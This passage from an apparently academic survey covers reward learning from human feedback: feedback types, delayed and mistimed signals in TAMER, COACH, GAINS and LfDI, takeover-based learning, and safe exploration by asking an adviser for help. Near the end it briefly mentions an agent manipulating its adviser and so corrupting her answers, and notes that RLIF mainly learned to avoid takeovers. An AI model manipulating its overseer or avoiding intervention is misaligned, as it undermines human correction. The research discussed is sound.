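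In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten simulated tasks to compare six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Programs generated all the feedback. The two kinds that used groups generally worked best and were also less affected by random errors that the researchers added. However, people might find it hard to judge a group of situations that an algorithm has put together.

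The researchers then trained agents on the average of all six learned reward functions. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, this matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, it did no better than a single kind did on average. Giving more weight to reward functions with lower estimated uncertainty didn't reliably help. Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been poor, and their preliminary tests favoured combining a few selected kinds over using all six.

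Different kinds of feedback also rule out different mistakes. Larian, Lin and colleagues measured how far each kind narrows down the possible reward functions in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them the most and stop commands the least. A demonstration implies that one trip is at least as good as every other trip from the same starting point, while a comparison involves only two trips. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two trips, including two bad ones that nobody would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulated grids, where demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons later.

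Stop commands can still be a better choice than comparisons for a particular hazard. In a simulated task with lava, Larian and colleagues found that the agent learned more from randomly selected stop commands than from randomly selected comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while most comparisons were between trips in which it touched about the same amount of lava.

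They also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. Suppose every wet patch in the robot's warehouse is on a ramp. The adviser's feedback can show that she wants the robot to avoid those places, but not whether she objects to the water or the slope. Feedback from a second building with a dry ramp could show which. Their teaching method therefore selects a small set of environments that distinguish between the reward functions still consistent with the feedback, then selects feedback within them. In a grid task, agents taught this way performed optimally in layouts they had not seen, while agents that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not.

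These results assume a teacher who never makes a mistake, which is the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. In that limit, as in Bennett and colleagues' method, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true reward function. With a finite $\beta$, a wrong answer only makes the true function less probable, but the agent needs more feedback to reach the same confidence.

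## Delayed and badly timed signals

Even feedback that is always correct can mislead a robot if the robot links it to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so by the time the trainer responded to an action with a button press, the robot had usually made about 6 to 24 more decisions.

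Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions a signal applies to. It is necessary with ordinary rewards too, since the agent receives its 10 points for a delivery only at the end of the trip. A person giving signals adds a further delay, which varies from one signal to the next.

### Spreading a signal over recent actions

TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval of each action, treats her delay as random. It gives each recent action a share of the signal equal to the probability that she meant that action. If an action lasted from time $t^s$ to $t^e$ and the signal came at $t^f$, the share is

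$$c = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

where $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the assumed probability density of the delay. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks inspired this approach.

Suppose each of the delivery robot's actions takes 0.3 seconds. The adviser presses "bad" because the robot has turned onto the short route, but by then it has straightened up and begun to accelerate. The table shows two ways of dividing the signal among the robot's recent actions. The uniform distribution, which MacGlashan and colleagues used when they ran TAMER, makes every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds equally likely. The gamma distribution has parameters 2.0 and 0.28 and an average delay of 0.56 seconds. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used it in a more recent version of TAMER.

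| Action | Time before the press | Uniform share | Gamma share |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows down | 1.0 to 0.7 s | 17% | 16% |
| turns onto the short route | 0.7 to 0.4 s | 50% | 29% |
| straightens up | 0.4 to 0.1 s | 33% | 37% |
| accelerates | 0.1 to 0 s | 0% | 5% |

For example, the turn covers 0.3 of the 0.6 seconds in the uniform range, so it gets half the blame. The gamma distribution assigns the largest share to straightening up, which did no harm, and the remaining 13% to actions more than a second old.

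*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes one version in which the robot multiplies the signal by each action's share. With the uniform distribution, a "bad" worth −1 gives the turn a target of −0.5 and slowing down a target of −0.17. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the target at −1 for every action and uses the share to weight the squared error. With this second method, if the same sequence recurs and the adviser objects each time, the estimates for slowing down, turning and straightening up all approach −1, and the estimate for turning does so fastest. The robot would then avoid slowing down at the junction as well as turning. It can correct this only if it sometimes slows down there without turning and receives better feedback.

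The assumed delay also has to suit the task. Warnell and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Bowling with a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Poole and Lee report that a wide uniform distribution worked well in this game, while the gamma distribution did far worse. A trainer who waits to see where the ball goes may respond several seconds after the throw, and the gamma distribution gives only a 0.6% probability to delays of over 2 seconds. But a wide range spreads each signal over more actions. With a range of 0.2 to 4 seconds, the robot's turn would get just 8% of the blame. Poole and Lee consider the best choice of distribution largely unexplored.

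### A fixed shift and a fading memory

COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, has a real-time version that handles delay more simply. It assumes that feedback refers to what the agent did $d$ decisions ago, then lets the effect fade over earlier decisions. Like E-COACH, it applies each piece of feedback $f$ to a running total $e$ of update directions, called an eligibility trace. Here, though, the agent multiplies the old total by a decay rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, at every decision:

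$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6 decisions, or 0.198 seconds, and $\lambda$ to 0.95 for ordinary feedback. The decision 6 steps back therefore gets a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and so on. If the trainer took 0.8 seconds to respond, the decision she meant was about 24 steps back and gets a weight of 0.40, less than each of 18 later decisions. This may do little damage if the robot has been doing much the same thing throughout, as it often will at 30 decisions a second, but it does more if the robot has changed direction.

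Unlike TAMER's shares, these weights add up to far more than 1 (about 20 for a long run), so a single press can change the policy in many situations. The trainer could also make her feedback reach further back by pressing the +4 button, which used a second trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$. This trace still gives a weight of 0.83 to what the robot did a minute earlier.

The trainer used this to teach the robot to approach a cylinder. She had already trained it to follow a ball, so she used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. She then pressed +4 once, which reinforced the turn, the approach and the stop. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The same lesson failed with TAMER because it can't reinforce a long history. But a long trace also reinforces mistakes. If the delivery robot had crossed a wet patch during that minute, the same press would have made it more likely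 to do so again.

How far to shift the feedback depends on the trainer and the task. In Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues found that a shift of one step worked. Each step lasted just over a second, about five times the delay MacGlashan and colleagues had assumed.

Brain signals might make the delay easier to predict, because the person doesn't have to decide to press anything. Poole and Lee describe a response to errors that has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A computer still has to detect this response in noisy recordings, so the timing could improve while mistakes about whether the person objected become more common.

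### A random delay and a wrong guess

Designers rarely know how a person's delays are distributed. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a wrong guess matters. A program simulated the human adviser in an 8-by-8 maze, labelling a move +1 if it brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Each label arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The agent assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

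Like policy invariant explicit shaping, DQN-TAMER learns separate values from the reward and from the advice, and gradually reduces the weight on the advice (here by 0.01% at every step). Arakawa and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned only from the maze's reward, one that added each label to the reward when the label arrived, and Deep TAMER, which used only the labels. The agent that added labels to the reward learned faster than the reward-only agent when there was no delay, but only about equally well when there was. Arakawa and colleagues say that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but in this maze it mostly just removed the benefit. DQN-TAMER performed best even though its assumption about the delay was wrong.

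Ignoring the delay makes an adviser seem less reliable. Suppose each move is as likely to be good as bad, and the agent always applies a label to its latest move. Three labels in ten reach the right move, and about half of the other seven happen to be correct anyway, so a perfect adviser appears to be right only 65% of the time.

The agent's wrong guess was less harmful because the true delay was always within the range it assumed. The agent spread each label over its last three moves, so each move receives its own label and, on average, two that belong to its neighbours. If the neighbours' labels average zero, good moves average +0.33 and bad ones −0.33, whatever the true odds of the three delays. Once the agent is competent, most neighbouring moves are good, so even a rare bad move averages +0.33. Good moves still rank higher because they average +1.

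The experiment showed that the agent tolerates a distribution with the wrong shape, but it did not test one with the wrong range. If every label arrived three or more steps late, the spread would always miss the move the adviser meant. The simulated adviser also kept the same standards as the agent improved.

### Signals that come too early

A warning before a collision usually comes after the decision that led to it. If the adviser shouts after the robot has turned towards a shelf, TAMER can still assign her signal to the turn. Her signal is harder to handle if she sees the turn coming and objects before the robot makes it. Deep TAMER gives zero weight to any action that starts after the feedback, so her objection would be assigned to whatever the robot was doing half a second earlier, perhaps driving straight along a dry corridor.

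Designers could let the assumed range include negative delays, for instance from −0.5 to 0.8 seconds, so that a signal can apply to an action that comes after it. The robot would then wait half a second after each signal before learning from it. However, if the robot responds to the warning by taking the long route, the wider range assigns part of the blame to that route. The robot cannot blame the turn the adviser objected to, because that turn never happened and is not in its record.

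It seems better to treat such a warning as guidance about future actions than as feedback on past ones. A robot with separate buttons for "don't" and "that was wrong" wouldn't have to infer from timing which one a person meant, as long as people in a hurry still pressed the right one.

People may also act early just because danger is near. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a driving simulator example in which a program trained to imitate people's decisions to take control assigned a high probability of takeover to a moment when the car was safe. They attribute this to people being too cautious near hazards. In their method, the person has more time to think because she judges whether a handover was justified after it has happened. The method assumes these later judgements are accurate.

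### Takeovers as evidence

When an adviser takes the controls, her steering shows the robot what she would do, and the takeover itself suggests that the robot was doing badly. RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2024) learns from the takeover alone. As Xue and colleagues describe it, the agent receives −1 for the last action before a takeover. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to avoid situations in which people take control, without assuming that they steer well.

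The agent's value estimates reduce the problem of delay by carrying the penalty back to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.97, a turn that always leads to a takeover 24 decisions later has a value of −0.48, even though the −1 penalty went to a harmless action just before the takeover. But if the adviser takes over early on one trip, late on another and not at all on a third, the same turn produces different returns.

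In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how inconsistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. Over half of the interventions differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, which is over 3.3 seconds.

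Both operators therefore judged the same video differently the second time. Unlike in live supervision, an operator already knew on the second viewing how the robot would fail, and nobody had to worry about real damage. These differences could have skewed the result in either direction. Two people are also too few to show how widely operators vary.

### A distribution of returns instead of an average

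GAINS handles this variation by learning a distribution of possible returns for each action. The agent gets +10 for completing a task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before a takeover. Two neural networks each estimate 25 quantiles, values that divide the possible returns from worst to best. GAINS discards the 2 highest of these 50 estimates when computing training targets, to avoid overestimating the return of an action.

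The agent then chooses pessimistically. It samples several candidate actions, averages only the lower part of each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a puddle quickly or go around it. Crossing has ten equally likely outcomes: seven deliveries worth 9 points and three takeovers worth −1. Going around always earns 5 points.

| Part of the distribution averaged | Crossing | Going around | Choice |
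|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 6.0 | 5 | cross |
| lowest 90% | 5.7 | 5 | cross |
| lowest 70% | 4.7 | 5 | go around |
| lowest 50% | 3.0 | 5 | go around |

Zhang and colleagues used the lowest 50% or 70%, depending on the task. With the lowest 90%, the agent learned less efficiently in both tasks they examined, and in one its final success rate was below 80%. With only the lowest 10%, it learned more slowly in the simpler task because it was too cautious.

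In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, a reported improvement of 44% (probably percentage points) over RLIF. It also clearly did best at straightening a rope. In two easier tasks, an older method that imitates the better actions in its data did about as well as GAINS. On two real robots, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, perhaps because the operator couldn't see the socket well enough to intervene at the right time.

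Zhang and colleagues helped RLIF in the comparison by giving it the same rewards for success and penalties for safety violations as GAINS, because the original version learned mainly to avoid takeovers and its performance soon fell. However, in the simulations, people decided only when to intervene, and trained policies supplied the corrections. In the two tasks where GAINS clearly led, those policies had been trained with GAINS, so the data they produced may have suited it.

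It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from handling inconsistent timing. In the box task, removing the pessimistic choice reduced success by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. The standard training formula limits the influence of any error larger than 1, so an agent is slow to learn from a success worth 10. GAINS raises this limit to 10, and undoing that change reduced success more, by 30.7%. The higher limit helps with rare, large rewards regardless of how people time their takeovers. Repeating the experiment with consistently timed takeovers would show whether GAINS's lead shrinks, but Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately vary the timing.

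### Learning from how much the adviser tolerated

If an adviser takes over late, just before a robot hits a shelf, a robot learning by imitation sees how to escape a collision but not how to avoid drifting towards the shelf. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) try to infer what the robot missed from information about how late the adviser was. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), is a form of imitation learning, so the agent copies an expert instead of maximising a reward.

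They assume that the adviser privately assigns a cost to each of the agent's actions and adds up the costs over a recent window of $w$ steps. She takes over when the total exceeds her tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

An attentive adviser has a low tolerance for error and acts after a small mistake, while a distracted one has a high tolerance and acts only after more errors build up. A single serious error can exceed either tolerance immediately.

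The agent cannot see these costs, but it can compare segments of its trips. Suppose the adviser takes over during one segment when her tolerance is 3, and lets a segment of another trip pass when her tolerance is 2. The first segment must have cost more than 3 and the second at most 2, so the first was worse. If her tolerance on the second trip had been 4, that segment could have cost 3.5, and the agent could not tell which was worse. A segment without a takeover is therefore evidence of good behaviour only if she was paying enough attention.

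LfDI uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a cost function to these comparisons. It also adds random errors to the expert's actions and trains the function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the error. It then trains the policy to copy the expert where expert data exist and to keep the learned cost low everywhere else, including in the early drift that the expert never corrected.

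Human experts supervised the agent in three driving simulations, but Zhu and colleagues do not say how many experts took part. The table compares LfDI with three other methods. HG-DAgger copies the experts' corrections, EIL also penalises the states in a fixed window before each takeover, and the third method learns costs from people's direct comparisons of segments. A run counts as "ended" if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

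| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| Direct comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI's lead is large on the highway and small at the intersection, where the difference in ended runs is about one standard deviation. The highway task also had the most takeovers, over 2,200, so the method may need many of them to work well. EIL's failure on the highway fits the argument about delay. EIL treats everything outside its window as good, so when the expert takes over late, it rewards the mistakes made before the window.

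In the other experiment, a human expert could not control the simulated humanoid robot, so a program triggered takeovers based on how far the agent's actions were from an expert policy's. With 150 takeovers, LfDI earned a reward of 3,863, against 3,739 for direct comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The standard deviations were over 300, so these results are only weak evidence that LfDI is better than direct comparisons.

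The same simulation gave clearer evidence that delay itself does harm. Trained on equally large sets of takeovers, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with low delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with high delays. However, the program's delays followed the tolerance rule exactly, whereas a person may be late because she is distracted, unsure or hoping that the agent will recover.

### Whether people can say how late they were

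LfDI depends on the adviser's tolerance at each takeover, which she reports afterwards. Zhu and colleagues assume that people generally know in hindsight how late they were but cannot give precise numbers, so they ask for one of four levels:

- 1: the agent made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
- 2: it made a serious one that would cause a crash within 10 steps, slowed down substantially or missed a clear opportunity.
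- 3: it would fail without immediate intervention.
- 4: it had already crashed, or the adviser took over too late to save it.

These levels describe how bad the situation had become more than how long it had lasted. That probably makes them easier to use, since a crash is easy to see. Telling level 2 from level 3 is harder because the adviser has to judge what would have happened without her intervention.

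Zhu and colleagues tested less accurate labels on the highway. During data collection, they had given the experts a target tolerance and raised it as the agent improved, but the experts didn't always keep to it. When LfDI used these targets instead of the experts' own reports, the distance fell from 928 to 706 and the share of ended runs rose from 34% to 58%, so the reports contained useful information that the targets lacked. Even with the targets, LfDI did better than the other methods.

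The adviser's reports may still be inaccurate. Suppose she was on the phone during a stretch that cost 2.5, when her true tolerance was 3, but later says she was watching closely and reports a tolerance of 1. On another trip, with a true tolerance of 1, she takes over after a total cost of 1.5. With correct labels, the agent would not compare these segments. With her mistaken label, it wrongly concludes that the segment costing 1.5 was worse than the one costing 2.5. Such errors may be especially likely for stretches without a takeover, because nothing marks when her attention lapsed.

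The GAINS videos give some reason for doubt, since people who cannot mark the same moment twice are unlikely to remember exactly when they should have acted. A scale with four broad levels may tolerate timing errors of a third of a second, but perhaps not of three seconds. Researchers could check this by having people label the same takeovers twice and comparing the labels with a simulator's record of when each mistake began.

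### Modelling the delay or tolerating it

TAMER, COACH and LfDI all rely on explicit assumptions about when or why people respond. When these assumptions are right, the agent can trace a signal to a particular mistake. For example, it can fully correct for an adviser who is always 0.8 seconds late by shifting her feedback 0.8 seconds earlier. Wrong assumptions may lead the agent to attribute the signal to the wrong action with high confidence.

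GAINS does not estimate the delay. It needs no labels from the adviser and can cope with timing that follows no simple rule, but it does not identify why an action's returns vary. Takeovers on three trips in ten could mean that the floor is sometimes wet or that the adviser is sometimes nervous. A pessimistic robot avoids the route in both cases, though this only makes sense if the floor is wet. Asking the adviser why she took over would distinguish the two.

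## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A robot that asks its adviser why she took over can use the answer only if it makes another trip. Suppose the delivery robot arrives in a new building and finds two doors that look identical. One opens onto a corridor where it can work from then on, earning 1 point per step. The other opens onto a staircase, and if the robot falls, it will stay at the bottom and earn nothing. The robot has tried neither door.

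*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two untried actions, one that leads to good results forever and one that leads to bad results forever, and it has no way to tell which is which.

### Why trial and error gives no guarantee

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with some reference policy. A method works if regret grows more slowly than time, or "sublinearly", because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

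*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show that no method can guarantee this when there are traps. In one building the staircase is behind the left door, and in the other it is behind the right. Suppose a learning method makes the robot open the left door with probability $p$ and the right door otherwise. The robot falls with probability $p$ in the first building and $1-p$ in the second, and one of these must be at least one half. Over $T$ steps, the expected loss is therefore about $T/2$ points or more in at least one of the buildings. The robot learns which building it is in as soon as it opens a door, but by then it may already have fallen. If it opens neither door, it never falls, but it loses all the points it could have earned in the corridor.

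Random exploration makes an irreversible mistake more likely when the trap stays within reach. If a robot passes an open stairwell at every step and takes the action that makes it fall 5% of the time, it has a 0.6% chance of not having fallen after 100 steps.

Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody resets it after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best that could be done from its current state, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs counts as a success if it does as well as possible from there. A few assume that the agent has enough knowledge in advance to avoid such mistakes. SABRE, for example, gives it a policy that is safe in every state.

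An adviser who knows the building can solve the problem with one answer. In most of the earlier examples, advice saved the robot time or prevented accidents, but the robot could have learned the same thing by itself. Here it can learn this only by taking the risk that the advice is meant to avoid.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with an adviser (whom they call a mentor) can do nearly as well as the adviser would while asking for help less and less often. At each step, the agent observes the state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the adviser shows it the action she would take, and then the agent acts. The agent never sees any rewards.

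They define regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{adviser}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{agent}}]$$

Each $G$ is the undiscounted sum of the rewards over $T$ steps. The adviser's total is taken over the states she would have reached if she did the job herself, which may differ from the agent's. If she would have taken the corridor and the robot falls down the stairs on its first step, its regret is $T-1$.

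The agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. The assumption that it can do so is called local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the action the adviser would take there. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

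The left-hand side measures the effect, in state $s$, of using the answer the adviser gave for $s'$. Suppose she told the robot to cross a puddle 50 cm wide, and it now faces one 52 cm wide. If $L$ is 0.5 per metre, reusing her answer changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 0.01.

Earning as much as the adviser requires more than surviving, so the full result also assumes that her two answers would lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. This is a demanding condition. Suppose she crosses puddles up to 60 cm wide and goes around wider ones. At 61 cm, crossing and going around may both be safe, but they take the robot to different places, so the condition fails for puddles just either side of her limit unless $L$ is enormous. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good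 description of the situation would place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't need to have this description or know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a state is from earlier ones, so the difficulty seems to remain in the measure of distance.

The agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. First, a default learner, which tries to predict the adviser's actions, proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest recorded situation in which the adviser recommended that action. If the distance to it exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks her what to do, follows her answer and records it.

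Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10 cm, and the adviser has said "cross" at 20 cm and "go around" at 80 cm.

- At 25 cm, the learner proposes crossing. The nearest "cross" is 5 cm away, so the robot crosses.
- At 50 cm, it proposes crossing again, but the nearest "cross" is 30 cm away, so the robot asks.
- At 75 cm, it mistakenly proposes crossing. The robot has a record only 5 cm away, but that one says "go around", so it asks.

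The agent also asks at random from time to time, so that the default learner keeps improving.

### How the guarantee is built

The proof uses three reductions to convert a simple learning problem into the robot's problem. The numbers below are for a run of a million steps in which a single number describes each state. They leave out constants and logarithms.

1. A learner that hears the right answer after every prediction makes very few mistakes in total, as long as the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. If it instead hears answers only at about 32,000 randomly chosen steps, it makes about $1{,}000{,}000/32{,}000$ times as many mistakes, or 32.
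2. The unfamiliarity rule limits the harm from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the 32 mistakes add up to about $0.03L$ of irreversible damage over the whole run. This total falls towards zero as runs get longer.
3. An agent with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the adviser. Its regret is at most about $T$ times the total damage, or $32{,}000L$, because a catastrophe can cost it every later reward.

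The third reduction relies on the guarantee in the second, which covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these definitions count failing to reach the places the adviser would reach as a catastrophe, so a robot cannot meet the guarantee just by never moving. Plaut and colleagues complete the argument by splitting regret into two parts and bounding each: the reward the agent loses by being in worse states than the adviser, and the reward it loses by acting worse than she would in those states.

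If $n$ numbers describe each state, the final theorem gives

$$\text{Regret} = O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

$$\text{Questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right)$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the class of policies that includes the adviser's policy, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how widely the next state is spread over the possible states. Another version does not require this spread and has no $1/\sigma$ terms, but its $d$ is a stricter measure of complexity.

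The exponent is always below 1, so regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time. But the exponent is very close to 1 when there are many dimensions. The table again shows only the power of $T$.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the average is one question in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 million |
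| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | $10^{22}$ |

At 30 decisions a second, $10^{22}$ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe, and a robot with a camera may need many more than ten numbers to describe what it sees. The number of steps is so large because the agent has to cover the space of situations with questions, and the number of small regions in that space multiplies with each dimension. These are upper bounds, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they suggest that starting with recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

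### What earlier results assumed

Kosoy's agent also asks for help with irreversible choices. The agents in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) do too. The results depend on quite different assumptions.

| Result | States | What the helper must provide | Can the agent surpass the adviser? |
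|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finite | only safe actions, and the best action some of the time | yes |
| Maillard and colleagues | finite | trial runs of policies that the agent specifies | there is no adviser's policy to surpass |
| Cohen and Hutter | no limit | actions, which must be safe if the agent's are to be | yes |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinite | actions, which need not be the best | the method doesn't aim to |

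Plaut and colleagues' agent sees no rewards and learns only to predict the adviser, so it cannot discover a better route than hers.

Kosoy's agent can learn from an adviser which actions are safe without copying how often she takes them. If several corridors are safe and the adviser takes the fastest one only a tenth of the time, a robot that copied her would usually be slow. Kosoy's agent can instead infer that the fast corridor is safe because she sometimes uses it, and then take it every time. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits, and discards those that become too improbable. It picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and, for a stretch of steps, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it hands the decision to the adviser if any remaining hypothesis implies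 that she would never take the proposed action.

For a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound on regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the bound on the number of questions as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which means planning about 10,000 steps ahead, these are 1,000 points of regret and 10 questions, leaving out constants. But the constants matter because both bounds grow with at least the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so ten hypotheses would multiply them by more than 30.

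Maillard and colleagues' agent asks what would happen if it took an action, instead of asking which action to take. At the two doors, this might mean having someone send a spare robot through one of them. In a large class of environments with traps, the agent's regret (by a measure they call active regret) grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of trial steps it needs grows only as $\log T$. Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bounds of both Kosoy and Maillard and colleagues grow in proportion to the number of states, so they mean little in a world where states rarely repeat.

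### Pessimism about events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter drop almost all assumptions about the environment. Their agent considers a possibly infinite list of world-models, and a number $\beta$ sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

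Suppose the robot gives a 90% probability to a model in which the floor ahead is solid and 10% to one in which it collapses and all later rewards are zero. With $\beta = 0.8$, the robot considers only the first model and goes ahead. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both, so going ahead has a worst-case value of zero. The robot then does something else, or asks the adviser for help if every option has a worst-case value of zero. It also asks for help when a randomly drawn estimate of how well the adviser would do exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

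In the limit, the agent's policy does at least as well as the adviser's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For any such event, say a fire, there is a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until a fire starts and then gives zero reward forever. As long as there has been no fire, the agent's observations can't count against $\mu_E$ compared with the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models considered and starting a fire looks worthless. The probability that the agent never starts the first one is at least

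$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial probability of that model. If it is 1%, then $\beta = 0.9995$ gives a probability of at least 95%.

This works for harms that nobody thought to describe, such as the slips that the delivery robot's reward function left out. But it also applies to beneficial events, so the robot would be just as unlikely to make the first delivery to a new dock until the adviser had shown it one.

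The agent can still improve on the adviser by choosing among actions she already takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, she tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

This generality makes the agent intractable except with very simple sets of models, and there is no bound on how long it takes to match the adviser. Cohen and Hutter also compare the agent's policy with the adviser's from whatever situation the agent has reached. A robot that fell down the stairs would still match the adviser if it then did as well as an adviser starting at the bottom, so any protection against falling has to come from the theorem about unprecedented events.

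### What the adviser has to be like

In all the protocols that rely on an adviser's actions, she answers before the agent has to act. However, the TurtleBot in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments made up to 24 decisions before its trainer's feedback arrived. A robot in front of two closed doors can wait for an answer, but one already rolling towards the stairs would need to notice that the situation is unfamiliar while it can still stop safely, which the proofs don't cover.

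The adviser also has to act safely. Plaut and colleagues' theorem doesn't require this, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as she would. If she would have opened the wrong door and gone down the stairs, a robot that does the same has no regret relative to her. The theorem also assumes that her policy always gives the same answer in the same state, so it doesn't cover someone who occasionally presses the wrong button.

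Random errors are more dangerous when they cannot be undone. If the adviser picks the wrong door once in 1,000 times on average and the robot asks her about 1,000 such doors, the chance of at least one fall is 63%. Kosoy allowed the adviser to make such mistakes in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and a reader asked how this could be safe when she might fall into the trap herself. The post's theorem requires the adviser to become more reliable as the agent plans further ahead.

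The same post allows for the adviser becoming "corrupt", for instance because somebody tampers with the channel carrying her answers or because the agent manipulates her. The agent can still learn to do well, but only if the adviser avoids corruption as strongly as she would if the agent were going to do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy calls this condition unrealistically strong.

An adviser may have beliefs about the building rather than knowledge. Kosoy shows that the agent can then do about as well as possible, judged by those beliefs, if it is right about how well calibrated they are. The agent still needs some knowledge from the adviser, because nothing else distinguishes the two doors.

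The person helping the agent must also be available. Even in one dimension, 32,000 questions in a million steps is a lot for one person to answer, whether or not each answer is worth the interruption.

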